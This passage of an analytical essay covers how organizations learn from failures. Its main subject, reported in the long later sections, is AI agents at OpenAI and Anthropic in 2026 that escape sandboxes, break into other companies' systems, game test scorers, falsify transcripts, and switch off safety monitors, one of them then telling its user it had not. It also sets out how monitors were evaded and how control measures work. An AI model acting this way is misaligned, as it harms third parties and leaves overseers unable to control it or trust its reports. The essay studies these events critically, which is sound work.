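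Mathias Habib, who was 15, died by suicide in Lebanon on 22 April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism over three months and did not alert anyone when he asked it about ending his life on 30 March. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six weeks earlier, so a different model answered him in that conversation. If their account is accurate, retiring GPT-4o did not end this type of failure.

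The newer models may be safer even if they still lead to lawsuits. As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot with 500 million weekly users seriously misled one vulnerable person per million users each week, it would mislead 500 people a week. A successor that was ten times safer would still mislead 50, and some of their families would sue. Lawsuits can therefore show that a failure persists, but not whether it has become rarer. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish its test results for old and new models side by side.

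Grok fits the defence less well. The failures in May and July 2025 came from instructions that people at xAI had written, and a more capable model would have followed them at least as closely. The sexualized images spread because Grok on X could now make them on request. Each of these failures, like OpenAI's, came with a change the company had just made, and two of those changes were updates meant to improve the chatbot. Releasing a new version can therefore expose the public to new failures even if it removes old ones.

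The defence is probably strongest where a chatbot fails because it lacks some ability. Models invented references when they could not look them up, and they do so less now that many of them can. But GPT-4o flattered people because OpenAI had rewarded it for pleasing them, and Grok echoed extremists because xAI had told it to match their tone. Making a model more capable does not correct what it was rewarded for or told to do, and may make its flattery more convincing. If this explanation is right, invented references should become rarer at every company as models improve, while sycophancy should fall mainly at companies that change what they reward.

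## Self-driving cars: crashes investigated by outsiders

OpenAI and xAI investigated their own chatbots and largely chose what to publish. Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States have less choice, because two federal agencies investigate their failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and can compel companies to report crashes, fine them and order recalls. The NTSB, which investigated Flight 514, has no such powers. It works out what happened, names a probable cause and recommends changes, which companies typically adopt, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

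The NTSB does not assign blame in its inquiries. Its proceedings have no opposing parties, and federal law bars people who sue for damages over an accident from using its report as evidence. A company therefore risks less by handing over its data. The NTSB can also criticise regulators, as it did the FAA.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from data that Uber supplied.

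The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent stops. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually.

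Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off during tests because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also asked why Uber had depended on her. About five months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones, retrained nine and dismissed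 nine. This was single-loop learning, since Uber corrected the drivers it caught without changing how it supervised the rest. People who monitor a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB found that Uber had not taken adequate precautions against it. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

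Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. That record was reassuring in the same way as the shuttle's 24 safe flights. Yet drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its drivers to expect them, but the software's designers had left them out.

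Uber stopped testing the next day and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had stopped switching off Volvo's braking, removed the one-second delay, and changed the software to remember an object's path and expect jaywalkers. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and created a safety department separate from the developers. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

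These changes went well beyond fixing the faulty code, and the NTSB judged that they began to address the problems. Uber expected its full safety management system to take four to five years to build, but it sold its self-driving division in December 2020, so nobody can know whether the improvement would have lasted longer than NASA's did after Challenger.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March, but the assessments were still voluntary three and a half years later, when a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, badly injured a pedestrian.

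### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, staff considered it "the biggest issue", but the presenters did not mention it. They planned instead to play a video of the whole accident and answer questions. Poor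 internet connections probably kept NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles from seeing the dragging. At a later meeting the video played properly, and city officials immediately asked about the dragging.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but left the dragging out of its written crash report and an update a week later. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the first report. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, which made them careless about reporting the rest of what happened.

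California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left the company. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and meet conditions for three years in return for a suspended prosecution, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, citing its cost and growing competition.

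The law firm and the prosecutors reached different conclusions about intent. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel harshly criticized Cruise's leaders, but it was working for the company and did not interview the regulators. Some employees Cruise had laid off also declined to talk to it.

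Quinn Emanuel did not examine whether Cruise's cars were safe. An engineering firm investigated the technical root cause, and Cruise published a redacted copy of the firm's findings. But the recall notice disclosed that the car might pull over after a collision when it should stay still, so any competitor could have checked its own software for the same fault.

There is little evidence that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, learned from Cruise's crash, though it certainly gained from losing a competitor. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane while a remote worker called the emergency services. The worker directed it to the kerb only later. This is how Cruise's car should have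 behaved, but Waymo may have designed its cars this way before 2023. The crashes also differed, because the child was able to get up and walk away.

### What compulsory crash reports reveal

Cruise's omission led to a criminal charge because the company was legally required to report the crash. NHTSA introduced this requirement in June 2021 through an order covering crashes that cause injury or property damage, if an automated driving system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. In 2023 a company had to report a serious crash within a day and update the report after ten days. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, no longer have to file the ten-day update, and can leave out minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage.

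Pilots report to NASA voluntarily and in confidence, which encourages candour. Compulsory reports cover more failures, but a company that fears the consequences may write as little as possible. Some Cruise employees believed they only had to describe the collision, although the order asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

Outsiders can use these reports to count crashes by company and severity, but they cannot calculate a crash rate because the order does not require companies to report miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's own researchers analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They found 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious or fatal injury than expected from human drivers in the same areas, and 92 percent fewer crashes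 that injured pedestrians.

Waymo's researchers chose the comparison, but others can check the number of crashes against NHTSA's data. The figures cover too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, which works out to less than one death in 56.7 million miles.

A comparison with human drivers also depends on the starting speed it assumes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car in Santa Monica slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child. According to the company's model, an attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. That comparison assumes the human would also have started at 17 miles per hour, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly near a school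 at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation into how the car was meant to behave in those conditions.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's order would not have revealed that Waymo's cars were passing buses with their lights flashing and stop arms out, because the cars hit no one. Outsiders learned of it from a video filmed in Atlanta, which led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, and from cameras the school district in Austin, Texas, had mounted on its buses.

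Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. In December it filed a recall for that update, covering 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Cameras in Austin kept recording school bus violations. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News, 2026) reports at least four in the city between the update and late January. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, and said the company refused.

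The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026, and its preliminary findings suggest that a remote worker's error contributed to one violation. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly behind a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Waymo, like Uber, had relied on a person to catch the car's mistakes. Better driving software would have prevented this violation only if it had relied less on the worker.

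On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a second, a recall query of 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether Waymo's repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found the repair inadequate, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

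Those violations show that the update did not end the failure, but it may still have helped. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed 20 buses in the three school months before the update and 25 in the eight school months after it. Most of the violations would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than half. A larger fleet or more bus cameras could also raise the later count. To judge the update, outsiders need the dates of all the violations and the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, but NHTSA's total is not public.

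Waymo argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo car. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing the totals doesn't establish which is safer. Waymo's cars also share software, so a flaw can affect the whole fleet, though a good repair can fix it in every car.

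### Where outside investigation fell short

The NTSB was most useful in Tempe, where it traced the crash from a distracted driver to the company's decisions and then to weak government oversight. But it could not make NHTSA or Arizona act on its recommendations. In San Francisco, the regulators' powers mattered more than the quality of any report. California could take Cruise's cars off the road, and prosecutors could punish the company for giving an incomplete account, but neither power required competitors to check their own cars. In Waymo's case, NHTSA later checked whether a repair had worked. No outside body was obliged to make a similar check after OpenAI withdrew its flattering model. Even so, NHTSA relied partly on a school district's cameras to learn that Waymo's failure had continued.

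These investigations were slow. The NTSB published its report on Tempe 20 months after the crash, and by then Uber had been testing again for 11 months. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's repair almost a year after the update, and the NTSB expected its school bus investigation to last until early 2027. The software at fault may no longer be in use by then, as with retired chatbots.

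## OpenAI's agents from May to November 2026

No agency like the NTSB investigates incidents involving AI agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI wrote the fullest account and chose which dates three outside researchers could study. Its account is candid for a company describing its own failure. It gives the days on which staff saw warnings and, in most cases, what they decided.

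### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what they can access. The agents need software packages for their work, so OpenAI let them download these from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the first sign of trouble came on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file of its own to this server. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note there asking others to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and began to leave their own, and agents came to use the server as a message board.

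By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet without permission. Around that date an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about either. The agents kept using the board, and a month later they took administrator control of the server.

On 27 June, the day after that takeover, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on flawed software. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Because ExploitGym involves hacking, the alert may have looked like a normal part of the test, but tracing it to the test did not show that the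 activity was harmless.

The agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage discovered the takeover the next day. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, brought up a replacement without the known weaknesses, and told the software's developer about the flaw. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen messages on it in May. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because the leaders came to treat the problem as one compromised server without anyone needing to hide anything.

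OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the replacement server came online, agents reached the internet through it, and later that day they set up a new message board. The repair had closed the routes that OpenAI knew about but had not changed whatever made the agents look for them. It also could not undo what the research model behind most of the later attack had learned while training in the weeks when the first board was running.

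### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents used login details that people had left exposed online, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from the research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. Some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model OpenAI already sold. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for both so that ExploitGym would measure their full ability.

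OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its network. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days. Staff began to shut down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

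### A rare confluence or a rising trend

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that came from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names three: impossible tasks in the test, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

The evidence for the first is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators say that some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. The agents' persistence also mattered. They rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the board. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than it allows in its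 products.

OpenAI's later review of these models' training fits less well with the word "rare". Cheating had become more frequent during the training runs that led to the attack, and in one run the models had also probed the surrounding computer systems more often. The number of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply.

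Two examples show how training encouraged this. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to the original and copied it, and training rewarded it because the copy matched perfectly. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using an interface that couldn't set the time. It took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time from there, and training rewarded that too. Like many tasks in ExploitGym, the second task was impossible within the limits set for the agent, and the agent had learned that it could finish such a task by breaking those limits.

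So the attack may have been rare even though the conditions for it were not. OpenAI had chosen to train for persistence, and its training had rewarded agents for going around obstacles. It believes the improvised messages grew out of training models to work together. In OpenAI's defence, it measured these trends only afterwards, with better methods than it had in June. It also reports that when it gave models the standard instructions and software of its coding product, their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1 percent of the earlier level. This suggests that bare test conditions made the behaviour much worse, but it also means that instructions were suppressing a tendency that was still there.

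### The same cause for ten years

OpenAI has had problems with reward hacking since at least 2016, when it described an agent that learned to circle in a boat-racing game, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. Nine years later, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, OpenAI's researchers used one model to monitor another's written reasoning during training. They found two ways of cheating that affected nearly all the training environments, and staff had to fix the weaknesses by hand. When the researchers penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

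Impossible tasks triggered the agents' 2026 attack on another company, and OpenAI had announced a fix for this trigger ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the company had trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or vague, and to cope better when its environment failed. OpenAI cautioned that these measures were imperfect.

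That meets the definition of a recurrence, with a qualification. GPT-5 may well have improved, and the main model in the attack was a prototype that never went through the preparation OpenAI gives a product. If GPT-5 did improve, the repair worked for the models that customers used but did not carry over to the ones OpenAI kept for itself. According to its August report, OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. But an organization can work hard for ten years patching each hack as it appears and still have the problem.

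### What METR and Redwood found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the second message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in the test, because the results would help the others.

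OpenAI says the agents went looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They held back from using it because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without accessing Hugging Face.

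The right fix depends on why agents attack. If they want the answers, a developer can hide the answers better. But if they want to find out what the scorer will accept, hiding the answers won't help, and a stricter scorer may give them more reason to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some small false entries. The agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer and never about fooling people. Even so, false entries are a problem for developers, who rely on saved transcripts to trace causes. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but nobody has publicly reconciled them.

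Rare behaviour also becomes likely when enough agents are running. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a message board, a batch of 30,000 would still have about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one that would, and the others would only have to find the board. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, even though their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

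The researchers are open about the limits of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than 1,000 long transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they noted any important removals. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

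The larger gap is in the scope of their review. They examined what the agents did, but their agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The only published account so far of what the staff did on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July is OpenAI's own, whereas the NTSB independently examined the managers' decisions in Tempe.

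### Repairs and recurrences from August to November

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned training run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes these decisions to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be capable of severe cyberattacks. OpenAI admitted in the post that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. It now required such monitoring for all models at least as capable as Sol, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as those models used to produce output. If a serious alarm sounds and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work, whereas on 27 June the burden had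 been to show that an alarm was real.

OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards they require. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document.

The same type of failure happened again about a month later. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours. If the alarm was of the most serious grade, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes under the August rule. Even so, the contrast with July is large, and this time OpenAI paused training of all its most capable models.

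The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found unknown flaws in software it used and mistakes in how it had set up its services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these weaknesses let agents escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what it found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, giving its models stored copies of web pages to practise on. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes OpenAI's reasoning, which is based on the current state of alignment research and monitoring as well as the security of the internet.

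The outside reviewers METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its product safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

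On 3 October, two days after training resumed, an agent doing an internal coding job switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had been told during an earlier search not to send messages on the company's chat system, and it treated that instruction as a reason to disable the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI found that another agent, while copying the design of an existing program, had removed a safety monitor and then told the user it had not done so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguard. OpenAI rated neither incident among its most severe. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

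These incidents look related to the attack because in each an agent removed an obstacle to finishing its task and found a reading of its instructions that seemed to allow it. They differ from the attack in that nobody outside OpenAI was affected and no agent sought the internet. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's suggestion that this may be what it calls "benign" over-persistence. OpenAI also says it has no satisfying explanation and is testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. If the benign account is right, it is still a problem for the August repairs, which depend on monitors that an agent can remove by accident.

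In November OpenAI announced a central system that can stop any research job connected to it. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay at no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene, and explains that models stop producing output if the system fails. A faster switch helps only once someone has decided to use it. On 27 June staff were able to stop the test but advised that there was no need, and on 20 September most of the two and a half hours passed after the alarm. Another part of the design has received less notice but may matter more. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that each job must register with the system and be linked to an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe to run.

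On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether training encourages them to. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

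Critics compared these terms with a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders the same access as an employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, points out that the company can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and will choose which staff Apollo may talk to. In an NPR story carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. An outsider might learn there why staff let a test continue. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI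 into them, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which will let readers judge how much its findings are worth.

### Single-loop and double-loop responses

The table applies Argyris's distinction to OpenAI's responses.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the test continue after the alert | None |
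| 5–6 July | Replaced the server and closed known flaws | Single-loop |
| August | Tightened sandboxes and network controls | Single-loop |
| August | Extended monitoring to internal training and tests, with a duty to pause | Double-loop |
| August | Added training signals against cheating | Single-loop |
| 1 October | Resumed frontier training with no internet access | Double-loop |
| October | Made monitoring harder for agents to disable | Single-loop |
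| November | Built a faster way to stop jobs | Single-loop |
| November | Tied each research job to an approved safety case | Double-loop if reviewers turn some jobs down |
| November | Admitted four outside assessors | Too early to tell |

OpenAI's decision to extend monitoring is the clearest case of double-loop learning. OpenAI had concentrated its protections on products and the internal uses it considered riskiest, assuming that a model in an ordinary test was safe enough with less protection. It dropped that assumption after the attack showed it was wrong, even though the additional monitoring requires considerable computing power.

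Offline training is more debatable. OpenAI had let some other training jobs use the internet through a controlled service, and it gave that up even though models learn useful things that way, whereas NASA never gave up its launch schedule. But offline training could also be called single-loop, because it strengthens existing isolation: the ExploitGym agents were never supposed to have internet access. The new rule still depends on isolation working, and OpenAI's own agents had just shown that its isolation had gaps.

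Most of the training against cheating that OpenAI has described relies on other models to recognise and discourage bad behaviour, an approach that METR warned about in 2025. The August plan goes further by proposing to train models to be more honest about their failures and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. OpenAI has not published the thresholds. The plan contains no step for finding and removing impossible tasks, although OpenAI's own analysis ties those tasks to the attack more closely than anything else.

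The assessors could bring about double-loop learning if they report something unwelcome and OpenAI changes a rule because of it, but signing an agreement is not yet evidence of such learning.

### Whether OpenAI learned

The best argument that OpenAI learned from these incidents starts with its faster response. In July its agents reached the internet for 11 days before an alert led anyone to stop them, while in September the monitors needed 15 minutes. OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models twice while competing with companies that could keep going. It published the dates of its own missed warnings without a regulator forcing it to, and in October it reported two incidents that had hurt nobody and that it could easily have kept quiet. An organization that was coming to accept its agents' behaviour would be more likely to leave such events unreported. By this measure OpenAI's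 standard rose, since in June it continued a test after an agent took over a server, and by October it publicly reported a single disabled alert.

The argument that OpenAI did not learn is that it had the essential facts three times before the attack and made a real repair only after another company had been hurt. Each barrier it built afterwards turned out to have a gap, in July within two days and in September within about a month. California, which sued OpenAI in November, counts 80 incidents that it says show a loss of control, though more reports may only mean that OpenAI is looking harder. OpenAI also resumed training after 11 days, and three weeks later it still could not explain why its agents were disabling monitors. On this view, the company has become much better at catching agents that go out of bounds but has done little to reduce their tendency to look for a way out.

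Both cases are largely correct because they concern different things. OpenAI has learned a good deal about detection and containment, where its rule changes go beyond patching. There is much less evidence that it has changed what its training rewards, which is the cause that has been known longest and that its own report documents best.

In August, OpenAI charted how often its agents probed their surroundings and passed messages over the course of a training run. If it published the same charts for its next large run, and the rates stayed level or fell while the tasks became harder, that would be evidence that the repairs had reached the cause. But the rates could also fall because models had stopped writing about such plans in their reasoning, as the penalised model did in 2025. Apollo's team has four months, until mid-March 2027, to examine whether that reasoning would be detectable.

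## Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK institute: whether one developer's failure taught the others

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, giving other developers a reason to check their own agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing transcripts of its past hacking tests on 23 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet and halted all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems. It notified the organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

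The review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them accounted for the three breaches. Each test asked Claude to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. The prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli start-up contracted to build the tests. The earliest breach was in April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organizations it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. He also asked whether it could now confirm there were only three.

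In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, it found some that its first search had missed. These included a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but when Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the breach by its model Mythos 5, they missed it because they treated the systems it attacked as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning.

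Anthropic also changed its explanation within about six weeks. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single root cause in training. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

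### What Anthropic stopped and what it changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own hacking tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still paused when it published the post. Outside testers must now verify before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what it may not do, and watch each run, ready to end it if the model goes out of bounds. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, a step missing from OpenAI's August plan.

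Anthropic had assumed that a test containing only fictional companies carried little risk. Dropping that assumption was double-loop learning, and it came partly from another company's failure. Anthropic had been working on related problems since the spring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as rewarding cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

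Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models grow more capable. In February 2026, five months before these pauses, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The August post follows a similar line of thought, though it does not defend that change. It distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole field, which is meant to prevent a race to the bottom and needs coordination between companies and government. On that reasoning, a developer that stops alone would fall behind its competitors without stopping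 the race.

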